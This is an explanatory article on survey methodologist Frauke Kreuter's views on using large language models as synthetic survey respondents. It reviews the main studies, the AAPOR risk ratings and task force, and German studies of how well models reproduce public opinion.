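# Frauke Kreuter on large language models as survey respondents

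## What is a synthetic survey sample, and why do researchers disagree about it?

A synthetic survey sample is a set of survey answers that a language model generates in place of people. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican from Ohio, adds a survey question, and records the answer, then repeats this for hundreds or thousands of other descriptions. Some researchers call the result a silicon sample, and each simulated person is a synthetic respondent. Survey researchers disagree about whether these answers can replace real ones, and Frauke Kreuter has taken part in that debate in Europe and North America.

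Kreuter is a survey methodologist, which means she studies what makes survey data good or bad. She is Professor of Statistics and Data Science at LMU Munich and, according to her University of Maryland profile, co-directs Maryland's Social Data Science Center and teaches in its Joint Program in Survey Methodology. Until 2021 she headed the statistical methods group at Germany's Institute for Employment Research. She was the 2024–2025 president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and academic survey researchers.

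### Why surveys are under strain

Synthetic respondents are appealing first of all because real surveys are in trouble. The response rate of the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the US unemployment rate, has fallen over 15 years from the low 90s to the upper 60s in percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, says the cost of collecting the data is rising at an "unsustainable pace". One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. Commercial polls have much lower response rates. Verasight, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, puts the share of Americans who will answer a pollster's calls and texts at 0.5 to 2 percent, though Verasight is a survey firm with an interest in the matter.

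A low response rate makes a survey's estimate less precise, but it biases the estimate only if the people who don't respond differ from those who do on what is being measured. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* (2026) gives the example of young people, who respond less often and are more often unemployed, so an uncorrected survey would underestimate unemployment. Statistical agencies routinely correct for this, and Brookings sees little evidence so far that falling response rates have distorted the main economic figures.

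Survey methodologists sort these problems with a framework called total survey error, which lists the ways a survey can go wrong. *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research* (Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues, 2025), which Kreuter coauthored, lists five. Suppose a town library wants to know how much residents value it. If the questionnaire asks how often people visit, it measures something else (specification error). If it asks how much they enjoy "our excellent reading room", the wording pushes the answers up (measurement error). If the library writes only to card-holders, nobody else can reply (coverage error). Parents of small children may get the letter but never find time to reply (nonresponse error), and a clerk may type 1 where a resident wrote 7 (processing error). Accounts of survey error usually add sampling error, which occurs if, by chance, the 200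 residents drawn include too many keen readers.

A language model returns an answer for every persona, including personas of people whom no interviewer can reach. Rothschild and colleagues describe the hope that this will save money and perhaps reduce coverage and nonresponse error, though they rate the practice as high-risk. The errors do not simply disappear, because the accuracy of the results now depends on whether the generated answers match those that real people of each kind would have given.

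### How researchers build a synthetic sample

Given any piece of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word. Leah von der Heyde, who has tested synthetic samples on German voters, shows how this applies to surveys in her slides for a World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) webinar. After the words "I voted for", the possible next words include "Trump", "Harris" and "banana". Adding "I am a Republican" in front changes their probabilities.

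In the studies that started the dispute, researchers began with a real respondent from an existing survey, usually the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. They made a persona prompt by copying that person's traits into a template. A prompt might set the year to 2016 and describe a married white woman of 45 who has a bachelor's degree and an income of $80,000, is slightly conservative and a registered Republican, and regularly follows politics. The researchers then added the survey question and either recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer or drew one answer at random according to those probabilities. Repeating this for every respondent gave them a synthetic counterpart to each one, so they could compare the two sets of answers.

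Researchers still usually use persona prompts, according to the description of a session that Kreuter and her Munich colleague Anna-Carolina Haensch organised at the 2025 conference of the European Survey Research Association (ESRA). There are also more elaborate methods, such as training the model further on survey data.

### The founding argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave the method its theory in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, contains many biases rather than the single slant people usually speak of, because many kinds of people wrote the text it learned from. They also argued that the right description of a person can elicit the matching bias. They were looking for a property they named algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model mirror those in real groups of people.

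There is an obvious difficulty. The people who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters, so a model that has learned from their text has the wrong mix of backgrounds. The answer that Argyle and colleagues gave is a piece of elementary probability. Write V for a vote and B for a background (age, race, party and so on). Then:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B

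P(V | B) is the chance that someone with background B votes a certain way, and P(B) is the share of the population with that background. The researcher takes P(V | B) from the model and P(B) from a survey like the ANES, which has roughly the right mix of people. Generating one synthetic respondent for each real one does the reweighting automatically. Argyle and colleagues write that this works as long as the model has P(V | B) right. Reweighting cannot correct errors in the model's P(V | B).

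They ran three tests. In the first, GPT-3 produced short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, one set for each participant in an earlier human study. Human judges who did not know the source thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists. The judges also guessed the supposed writer's party correctly more often than chance (33%), though less often for GPT-3's lists (52.2%) than for human ones (59.5%).

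The second test, on presidential votes, matters most for the later dispute. GPT-3 received up to ten traits of each ANES respondent and had to complete a sentence about whom that person voted for. The correlations below are tetrachoric, a type meant for yes-or-no variables. This method assumes that the respondent's vote and GPT-3's prediction each reflect a position on an unobserved continuous scale, and it estimates how closely the two positions are correlated. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

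| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation, all voters | Correlation, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The overall correlations are impressive, especially for 2020, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the traits included party and ideology, and anybody who knows that a voter is a conservative Republican can guess the vote. The last column, from the fuller version of *Out of One, Many* (2022), covers people who lean towards neither party. Without party as a clue, the correlation had disappeared by 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists find these voters hard to predict too. That is fair, but these are the voters for whom pollsters most need a survey. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee an accurate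 total. GPT-3's error on the Republican share was largest, at six points, in the year when its correlation was highest.

For the third test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven ANES questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the human data and in the synthetic data. The two values differed by only 0.026 on average.

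Argyle and colleagues recommended silicon samples mainly for work that comes before a human survey, such as trying out question wordings or finding relationships worth testing, and did not claim to predict individuals. They pointed out that their first study had cost $29. By September 2025, other publications had cited their paper more than 1,300 times, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

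### How a correct average can hide wrong groups

The formula also shows how a synthetic sample can look right and be wrong. Take an invented population with two groups and one yes-or-no question:

| | Share of population | True support | Support in the synthetic sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The synthetic total is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%, which is correct, but both group figures are wrong. A researcher who trusted them would look for the cause of a 25-point divide that does not exist. Reweighting cannot fix the group figures, because the population weights are already correct. The total is right only by luck. In a region where group A makes up 40% and group B 60%, the same model would give 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%, while true support would still be 40%.

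### The challenge from Bisbee and colleagues

Something similar happened when five political scientists at Vanderbilt University tried the method on feeling thermometers, a different kind of question in which people rate a social group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) wrote a persona for each of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. They ran every persona 30 times through ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, with 16 groups to rate, which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

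ChatGPT did well on averages. Every mean rating fell within one standard deviation of the human mean, though that is a generous margin because people's ratings vary widely, and ChatGPT mostly reproduced the ranking of groups from coldest to warmest. It did worse within the parties. Synthetic Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, with some differences reaching 10 to 20 points. The synthetic data therefore made the United States look more hostile than it was.

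ChatGPT's answers also varied too little, which matters even for the modest uses that Argyle and colleagues had in mind. Bisbee and colleagues imagined a researcher who wants to test whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012, and who uses ChatGPT's answers to decide how many people to interview. The synthetic data showed a larger change than the human data and about half the spread, so the researcher would calculate that 33 partisans are enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change. The same calculation with the human data gives roughly 300.

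Social scientists usually want to know how variables are related, for instance whether older people rate a group more coldly than younger people with the same income and politics. They answer such questions with regression, which gives each trait a coefficient for its link to the rating when the other traits are held constant. Of the coefficients that Bisbee and colleagues estimated from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those, or about 15% of the total, had the opposite sign. ChatGPT came closest on ideology, exaggerated a real link between party and ratings, and did far worse on other traits.

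The results also depended on the prompt and the date. When Bisbee and colleagues left politics out of the personas, errors rose sharply in the ratings of the parties, liberals and conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. When they ran an identical prompt in April and again in July 2023, the most extreme ratings had moved towards the middle, apparently because OpenAI had updated the model in June. They considered this an easy case for ChatGPT because it involved American politics, a famous survey, and years that its training data covered. ChatGPT often did worse in their trials with other surveys and countries.

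Computer scientists have also questioned whether the models respond to the questions at all. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. They found that the order and labels of the options drove the answers, and that models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. When they averaged over different orders, most models' answers were split almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. Their main tests did not use personas, so the results do not refute Argyle and colleagues, but they do mean that a plausible-looking set of answers may partly reflect the layout of the question.

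### What the two sides disagree about

Argyle and colleagues and Bisbee and colleagues contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In both studies, the models' overall results were fairly close to the human ones, and the models did best when a persona's politics made the answer easy to predict. The researchers differ mostly in what they had the models predict and how they judged the results. A vote between two candidates is easier to predict than a rating from 0 to 100, and a high correlation is easier to achieve than a correct regression coefficient. Rothschild and colleagues similarly complain of "widely varying yardsticks" for the same application. Kreuter knew of the critical evidence as early as 2024, when she showed two of Bisbee and colleagues' charts, one on party differences and one on regression coefficients, in her talk *Leveraging AI for Survey Research*.

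Both papers used models that are far behind current ones, GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5, but the dispute continues. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used the much newer GPT 5.4 to compare a quick and a slow way of generating samples, and found that both still "diverge meaningfully" from human samples. Success also varies considerably by survey item and place. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03, and rose to 0.52 once the prompt named the country.

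## What has Kreuter said about replacing or supplementing people?

Between March 2024 and September 2025, Kreuter spoke or wrote about synthetic respondents several times, usually in a few sentences of a longer discussion of what AI can do for survey research. She was hopeful about using a language model to fill gaps in a real survey but doubtful about using one instead of a survey. Her most detailed criticism of synthetic respondents is in a paper written with five coauthors, so it is a joint position.

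### The 2024 talks

In the abstract for her March 2024 talk in Michigan, Kreuter lists synthetic data as one of three topics, along with questionnaire design and AI interviewers. She describes it as data that a model fabricates to keep the "core statistical properties" of the original while protecting privacy, and she mentions ethical problems and possible misuse. Statisticians used the term this way long before language models existed. For example, a tax office might publish artificial records so that outsiders can study them without identifying any taxpayer. People also use the term for a different exercise, such as asking a chatbot how a fictional voter from Bavaria would vote.

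Kreuter gives a written verdict on her slides for only one of the three topics, questionnaire design, where she calls a well-prompted model "certainly a valuable help". She shows charts from Bisbee and colleagues and one from von der Heyde's study of German voters without written comment. She may well have chosen them as a warning, but the findings come from those researchers.

In her slides for an October talk in Maryland, *Leveraging AI for Survey Statistics and Survey Research*, Kreuter writes that "Imputation is promising" and calls for an evaluation that compares imputation techniques. She adds that missing data are easier to handle when the reason they are missing is random or known, and that researchers should keep in mind possible biases from training data and prompts. These points concern gaps in a real survey, and she does not extend them to whole synthetic samples. Near the end,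 she names "junk science" as the threat and asks what guarantees would show that a result is worth publishing and how much detail about methods reviewers should demand.

### Filling the gaps in a real survey

The slide on imputation follows one about a model that two sociologists, Kim and Lee, describe in *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023). They trained it on the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972. Kreuter's slides list 68,846 people and 3,110 questions, while the current version of the paper lists the same number of people and 3,699 questions. The GSS has asked most of its questions only once or twice, so a table with a row for each person and a column for each question is mostly empty, and the model predicts the missing answers.

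It does this without persona prompts. Kim and Lee use Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each respondent and each survey year also has a list, which starts out random and which training adjusts until it helps predict respondents' real answers. People who answer alike end up with similar lists. Further layers combine the three lists, so the model can learn, for example, that ideology and the pandemic together shaped answers about vaccine mandates. The output is the probability that a given person would agree with a given question in a given year. Adding demographic traits made little difference, so Kim and Lee kept only party and ideology. The model therefore learns about people mainly from their own answers, whereas a silicon sample relies on a short description.

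In her March talk, Kreuter showed this work under the heading "matrix design" and reproduced Kim and Lee's example. A pollster who would normally ask 1,000 people the same ten questions could instead write twenty and ask each person ten. The interviews stay the same length and produce 10,000 real answers, and the model supplies the other 10,000. If the pollster decides at random who skips which question, the reason for every missing answer is known, which is the easier situation that Kreuter describes in October. A refusal to state an income is harder to handle, because it may depend on the income.

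Kim and Lee reduced every question to two possible answers, hid part of the real data and had the model predict it. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that the model gave a higher probability of agreeing for a randomly chosen "agree" answer than for a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Type of prediction | What is missing | AUC |
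|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 |
| Retrodiction | Everyone's answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 |
| Unasked questions | All answers to a question, in every year | 0.701 |

The current version of the paper includes part of the comparison Kreuter wanted. Matrix factorization, an older machine-learning method that uses patterns in who gave which answers but not the wording of the questions, scored 0.856 on imputation, almost as high as Kim and Lee's model. The language model had a clearer advantage in retrodiction, where matrix factorization scored 0.807 and MICE, the standard imputation method in survey research, scored 0.727. So the language model added little when filling scattered gaps, the use closest to what Kreuter called promising. It ought to help most with questions that nobody has asked before, since it can use their wording, but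 its accuracy there was much lower.

AUC also scores each answer separately. An analyst who wants to know whether older people are less trusting needs the filled-in answers to have the right relationship with age, and a high AUC does not guarantee this. Kim and Lee argue that researchers still need real surveys, both to fit such a model to individuals and to check its predictions.

### From January to May 2025

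Kreuter gave the longest account of her own views in *Modernizing Data Collection* (2025). She wrote the essay in January 2025, and the *Journal of Official Statistics* published it in September. It opens with the excitement about "Big Data" a decade earlier, when some people hoped that social media posts and administrative records would replace surveys. She writes that these sources proved useful as a supplement but often could not stand alone, because they had gaps and biases of their own.

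Kreuter treats synthetic data as one of the more controversial uses of language models. Bisbee and colleagues found that it distorted relationships between variables, which she compares to a known weakness of filling in missing values by regression. For example, an equation that predicts income from age and education assigns the same income to everyone of the same age and education. The filled-in incomes vary too little, and if the equation leaves out region, any link between income and region is lost.

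Kreuter notes that many researchers doubt that a model can "conjure entire datasets" to replace people's answers. She sees more potential in filling in missing answers and simulating hypothetical scenarios. If the model has learned from relevant past surveys, as Kim and Lee's has, its guesses might sometimes be better than dropping a respondent from the analysis. She still considers it an open question, as she did in October, whether they are better than established imputation methods. She also worries that a company may retrain its model between August and December, so that the same prompt gives a different result. She therefore considers open models more promising, since researchers can store a fixed version. She doesn't expect AI to save much money overall, because surveys may spend it on data scientists instead of fieldwork.

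In LMU's *Data scarcity and AI solutions* (January 2025), Kreuter predicts growing interest in traditional data collection, "if only because AI requires good comparative data". She does not discuss synthetic respondents there.

Kreuter's plainest statement came in May, in AAPOR's *2025 Presidential Address* (2025). She said that AI could eliminate nonresponse, since researchers can generate as many synthetic personas as they like. She then asked whether it would solve nonresponse bias and replied, "So far, the answer is a clear no." She gave no reasons and cited no study in the speech, and "so far" leaves room for later evidence.

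She spent more of the speech on what surveys could do for AI. ICPSR, a large archive of social science data, holds about 7 million variables from more than 21,000 studies, and Kreuter proposed turning them into training data. She also wanted developers to test how well their models represent society by comparing them with surveys, and suggested that AI companies might help pay for good surveys. Training on survey data might well produce better synthetic respondents, but people would have to keep answering surveys.

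### "Limited Impact, High Risk"

Two months later, Rothschild and colleagues, with Kreuter as one of the six authors, rated what AI could do at each stage of a survey:

| Role of AI | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Research colleague | Drafting and checking questions | High potential, manageable risk |
| Interviewer | Holding a conversation with a respondent | High potential, high risk |
| Respondent | Generating answers in place of people | Limited impact, high risk |
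| Labeler | Sorting open-ended answers into categories | High potential, medium risk |
| Modeler | Recoding variables and checking data | High potential, medium risk |
| Briefer | Letting users query results in plain language | High potential, manageable risk |

The authors based the ratings on their judgement of the literature and did not use a scoring formula. AI as respondent is the only role they did not rate as having high potential.

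Part of their case is that majority views may be over-represented in a model's training text, while some dialects, regions and media are under-represented, and that the model may also mimic common styles of rhetoric. This matters most for the groups that synthetic respondents are supposed to bring back into a survey. Suppose a survey reaches hardly any recent immigrants, and a researcher generates 200 of them to make up the numbers. If the training text about immigrants was written mainly by other people, the synthetic answers will reflect outsiders' impressions. They will also hide a gap in the data that readers could otherwise have noticed. Rothschild and colleagues warn of a "false sense of coverage", which could make misrepresentation worse.

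After a model has learned from text, companies fine-tune it to be pleasant to use. Rothschild and colleagues expect this to make the model too ready to agree with the questioner and too likely to choose the typical answer. They also expect the model to avoid socially unacceptable opinions, which is a serious problem for research on prejudice. They present these effects as possibilities and cite no experiment for them at that point, although Bisbee and colleagues had found too little variation in ChatGPT's answers.

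Rothschild and colleagues' argument about cost is less convincing. Online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, made human answers much cheaper in the 2000s and 2010s, so they see little left to save. But they concede that a model is cheaper still, and that many researchers will happily accept more error for a lower price. The argument also works only for people whom panels can reach cheaply, and a survey of surgeons costs far more than a survey of adults in general.

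Rothschild and colleagues suggest that models have seen many write-ups of surveys but few individual respondents' answers, and that this could distort their picture of how different groups respond. The support for this claim is very poor. Their source is GPT-3.5, which they asked about its training data on 6 May 2025, even though their own paper warns against trusting a model's survey answers. A language model cannot look up which texts it learned from, and it answers this question like any other, by generating plausible words. The claim may be true, but it needs evidence from the developers or from tests of what a model can reproduce.

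Rothschild and colleagues accept that synthetic respondents have had some success in narrow conditions, such as predicting how people with new combinations of traits would answer a known question, or how people would answer closely related questions from the same set. They liken this to multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), an established method that estimates opinion for each type of person, partly from similar types, and then weights the estimates by each type's share of the population. They also recommend using simulated pilot data to test the analysis code and the questionnaire's logic before fieldwork. Inaccurate answers do little harm there because nobody uses them to draw conclusions about the public. However, Rothschild and colleagues do not consider the method reliable at present for replicating human responses, even if only to correct coverage or nonresponse bias.

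They think research could reduce some of the risks, and want models fine-tuned for particular subjects, more openness about training data, and systematic tests across topics and populations. The tests should cover subgroup validity, which includes the disagreement within a group as well as its average. The tests should also check whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in real people, since social scientists often study these relationships.

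Meanwhile, Rothschild and colleagues want researchers to disclose more. At AAPOR's May 2025 conference, several presenters described their prompting methods as proprietary, so no one else could check them. Under the proposed rules, researchers would state whether they created any synthetic responses and name the model, its version and the date they used it. They would share sample prompts, explain who reviewed the output, and validate it against benchmarks for subgroups as well as for the whole distribution. They would also test whether ambiguous or misleading inputs make the model fail. Rothschild and colleagues consider this openness most critical for synthetic respondents, and they urge journals to add these standards to their author guidelines.

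### Why AI interviewers get a better rating

The ratings depend largely on whether a person can catch the model's mistakes. If a model drafts a bad question, an expert can fix it before any respondent sees it, although non-experts may trust the draft too much. Rothschild and colleagues rate the risk of AI interviewing as high because the interviewer talks to respondents unsupervised and may ask a leading question or mishandle private information. They also rate its potential as high, because a conversation could keep respondents interested and draw out richer answers, and those answers still come from people.

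In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), Kreuter and her coauthors randomly assigned students in a seminar to be interviewed about politics by either a fellow student or GPT-4. Research assistants then checked the transcripts of six human-led and five AI-led interviews and counted an average of 72 breaches of the interviewing guidelines per AI interview and 64 per human one. The human interviewers often failed to restate what a respondent had said, while GPT-4 often failed to follow up on surprising or unclear answers and sometimes praised the respondent, against instructions.

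Answers to GPT-4 were longer, averaging 52 words against 33. The research assistants rated them slightly more relevant (4.6 against 4.3) but less engaged (2.6 against 3.2) and less specific (3.1 against 3.6). These differences are very uncertain because there were so few interviews, and Wuttke and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Kreuter's summary in *Modernizing Data Collection* is more guarded than the paper's. She stresses the loss of empathy and engagement, which she thinks could matter for research on topics like mental health.

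In LMU's *AI has become transformative* (September 2025), Kreuter says "We now use AI to generate data". Her example is Ava, a bot that supports vaccine information campaigns, rather than synthetic respondents. She adds that this way of collecting data raises new questions about quality and reliability, but she does not discuss replacing people.

### The AAPOR task force

In a 2025 paper, Rothschild and colleagues proposed a commission or task force, ideally under AAPOR, to work out good practice for language models in surveys. AAPOR's Executive Council commissioned a report, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues' *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026). Rothschild, Buskirk and Hillygus, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper, are among the report's 13 authors, and their 2025 co-author Eckman is among the ten reviewers thanked in it. Kreuter is in neither group, so although she signed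 the proposal for a task force, the report's conclusions cannot count as hers.

The task force asks whether generated answers are public opinion, since they are at best a proxy for what people say when surveyed. Its members write "synthetic responses" rather than "synthetic samples" because no sampling has taken place. They place surveys without human respondents more or less outside the total survey error framework, which assumes there is a respondent.

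The task force sees the least danger in testing a questionnaire before it goes out. It considers filling in missing answers riskier, especially for groups that are rare or absent in the human data, or when the answers are not missing at random. This fits Kreuter's caution about imputation in October 2024. The task force considers samples made entirely of synthetic responses particularly risky, because they can look plausible but still get the spread of opinion and the links between answers wrong.

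Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues also improve on the 2025 paper's argument about cost. They acknowledge that synthetic responses could become cheaper than even low-cost online interviews, and that researchers will be most tempted to use them for populations that are expensive to reach. But they say models are probably least accurate for those populations, though they do not test this.

They call the research so far "rather mixed" and warn that results may change quickly as companies update their models. They require researchers to disclose which tasks they used AI for, how they validated and supervised its work, and the number of human respondents, which would be zero for a wholly synthetic poll.

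## What did the studies by Kreuter and Munich colleagues find?

Germany is a harder test for synthetic samples than the United States. Voters choose among six main parties instead of two, and language models are trained on far less German text than English. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, cite an estimate that less than 5% of the content on the internet is in German and more than half is in English. They wrote a persona for each 2017 respondent to the German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES), a large academic survey of German voters, and had GPT-3.5 predict how that person had voted. The predictions were inaccurate and biased towards the Greens and the Left, two left-of-centre parties. GPT-3.5 captured the tendencies of typical groups, such as committed party supporters, but missed the mix of considerations that sways individual voters. The journal version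 appeared in April 2025. Kreuter did not coauthor this paper, but she coauthored the four studies below.

### Where to look for a model's answer

Researchers can read a model's answer in the text it writes or, more quickly, offer lettered options and check which letter has the highest probability of coming first in the reply. But a chat model may well start with "Sure" or "As a voter from Bavaria", and then the let
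probabilities are a poor guide to the answer it goes on to write. In *"My Answer is C"*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), including Kreuter, found that the probabilities for the first token (a word or piece of a word) often do not match the answer in the text. So when a study reports that a model disagrees with a survey, part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers read the model's answer.

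The next Munich study therefore used written answers. In *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024) point out that much earlier work, including the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, relied on the first token.

### Germany's most important problem

GLES regularly asks people to name the most important problem facing Germany. They answer in their own words and usually name about two problems. Ma and colleagues described each respondent by age, gender, preferred party, region (East or West Germany), schooling and vocational training, and prompted three open models, Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemma, to answer in German as that person. The researchers sorted 1,500 of the models' answers into categories by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

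To compare the models with the survey they used two measures. Entropy describes how spread out a set of answers is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p), summed over all categories, where p is each category's share

Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 2 if the answers are split evenly over four categories, and 3 if they are split evenly over eight. It doesn't depend on which answers people give, so a model can match the survey's entropy even if its answers name the wrong problems.

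Jensen-Shannon distance does compare the answers themselves. It takes the average of the two distributions of answers, measures how far each one is from that average, and combines the results into a number between 0 (identical) and 1 (no answers in common). If a survey splits 50–50 between two answers, a synthetic sample that splits 80–20 is at a distance of about 0.27, and one in which everybody gives the same answer is at 0.56.

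These are the results for November 2019, with the largest categories and health:

| | Survey | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social policy | 24.8% | 16.0% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| Migration and integration | 24.1% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 7.2% |
| Environment | 14.6% | 14.8% | 35.3% | 1.2% |
| Economy | 9.0% | 20.2% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Health | 1.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 41.6% |
| Entropy | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.56 | 2.26 |
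| Distance to survey | – | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Gemma's main error was naming COVID-19 in about 42% of its answers, although the prompt gave the date as November 2019, before anyone in Germany had heard of the disease. Ma and colleagues dropped Gemma from the later analysis. Llama 2's answers had almost the same entropy as the survey's, so a researcher who checked only the variety of answers would miss that they named migration about a third as often as real people did and the economy more than twice as often.

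Ma and colleagues then repeated the exercise with Llama 2 for ten waves of the survey, up to December 2021. The model's answers changed with the date in the prompt, but more than people's answers did. In spring 2020, 92.4% of the model's answers were about health, compared with 59.5% of people's. In December 2021, the shares were 32.0% for the model and 57.9% for people. The distance between the model's answers and the survey's averaged 0.24.

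Llama 2 matched individual answers much less well than it matched totals. Cohen's kappa measures how often two sets of answers agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between Llama 2's answers and those of the people it was imitating, kappa was only 0.01 to 0.04, while a stratified draw of real answers from the same survey scored 0.21 to 0.29. This matters little to someone who only wants national totals, but it is discouraging for imputation, the use that Kreuter has called promising. Copying an answer from another respondent, an old way of filling gaps, would apparently have worked better than asking Llama 2.

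### A minus sign and a party gap

One conclusion in the paper does not follow from its own figures. Ma and colleagues correlated the entropy of the survey answers in each wave with Llama 2's distance from the survey and got r = −0.35. They interpret this as a worse fit when people's answers are more diverse, but a negative correlation means that the distance tended to be smaller, and the fit better, in waves with more diverse answers. The minus sign does not seem to be a misprint, since the rounded figures they give for the ten waves produce a correlation of about −0.32. A revised version from June 2025 keeps both the number and the interpretation. With only ten waves, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance, so it is poor evidence for either conclusion.

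Ma and colleagues also claim in their abstract, published in July 2025, that Llama 2 does better with groups whose members have similar opinions. A comparison of party supporters, averaged over all ten waves, separately supports this claim. Groups with less varied answers generally matched the survey more closely, but supporters of the Left and the Greens matched it better than this pattern would predict. Supporters of the far-right AfD matched it worse than predicted, and had the poorest match of all.

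The figures for November 2019 alone do not consistently show that language models simulate left-wing voters better, although this finding and von der Heyde and colleagues' result together might suggest it. Llama 2 did worst with supporters of the liberal FDP (0.37, against 0.33 for the AfD) and best with the Greens (0.23), but Mixtral did by far the worst with the Greens (0.56). Mixtral's synthetic Greens gave very similar answers, and Ma and colleagues suspect a stereotype. A model can evidently associate a party with the right issue and still misrepresent its supporters, because real Green voters also worry about pensions and schools.

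### What happens when the persona has only one trait

Ma and colleagues also tested how much each persona trait contributes, by removing traits one at a time and by giving Llama 2 only one trait. Using all six traits reduced the distance to the survey by 0.15 compared with a prompt that mentioned only German citizenship, and of the six, the preferred party helped most.

Single traits had a strange effect. The table shows Cramér's V, the measure of association from 0 to 1 that Argyle and colleagues also used, between a trait and the problem named:

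| Trait | Survey | Llama 2, this trait only | Llama 2, all traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Preferred party | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Education | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

East and West Germans name much the same problems, but Llama 2 gave quite different answers for the two groups when the prompt included only where a person lived. Adding the extra traits brought most of the associations closer to the survey's, but region and gender still had about twice as much influence as they did in the survey.

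This is a problem for the reweighting argument, which holds only if the model gives the right pattern of answers for people of a given background. The apparent effect of living in the East depended on what else the prompt mentioned, so a researcher studying regional differences could get a large one or a small one, and could not tell which to believe without a real survey.

### Looking for parties inside the model

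Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, examined the calculations a model makes before it produces an answer. Kreuter is one of the four authors. They studied 14 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, grouped into seven pairs. Each pair consists of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an aligned version, which its developers trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

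A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Inside each layer, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and one component of the layer, the multilayer perceptron, adds a further list to these:

addition = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a value vector, a list of numbers fixed during training. Each m is a single number that depends on the prompt and sets that vector's weight. A value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. If one makes the word "Greens" more likely, a prompt that gives it a large m makes that answer more probable.

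To find which of the many vectors relate to parties, Ball and colleagues used material from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire in which German parties explain their positions on short political statements. They fed these explanations to each model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from the model's internal numbers which party an explanation came from. Each party's probe defines a direction in the space of those numbers, and they kept the 20 value vectors that most closely matched that direction. They then ran persona prompts through the model, recorded the m values for each party's vectors, and converted these values into shares for the six parties. They compared the shares with the votes that GLES respondents reported for 2021.

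For this comparison they divided entropy by its maximum, so that 1 means an even split over all six parties. On this scale, shares of 25, 20, 15, 15, 15 and 10% score about 0.98, while shares of 62, 20, 9, 5, 2 and 2% score about 0.64. The aligned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group of personas, so its internal shares were almost even whoever the persona was. In GLES, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 across ideological groups alone, because real people on some parts of the political spectrum mostly agree on one or two parties.

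Most of the other models showed the same flat pattern, usually with more entropy than the survey, although two (Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B) tended to have less. Ball and colleagues presented the work at AAPOR's May 2025 conference and wrote on their poster that synthetic data lack the "variance and entropy" of real answers. That is confusing, because most of the models had too much entropy within groups and too little difference between groups.

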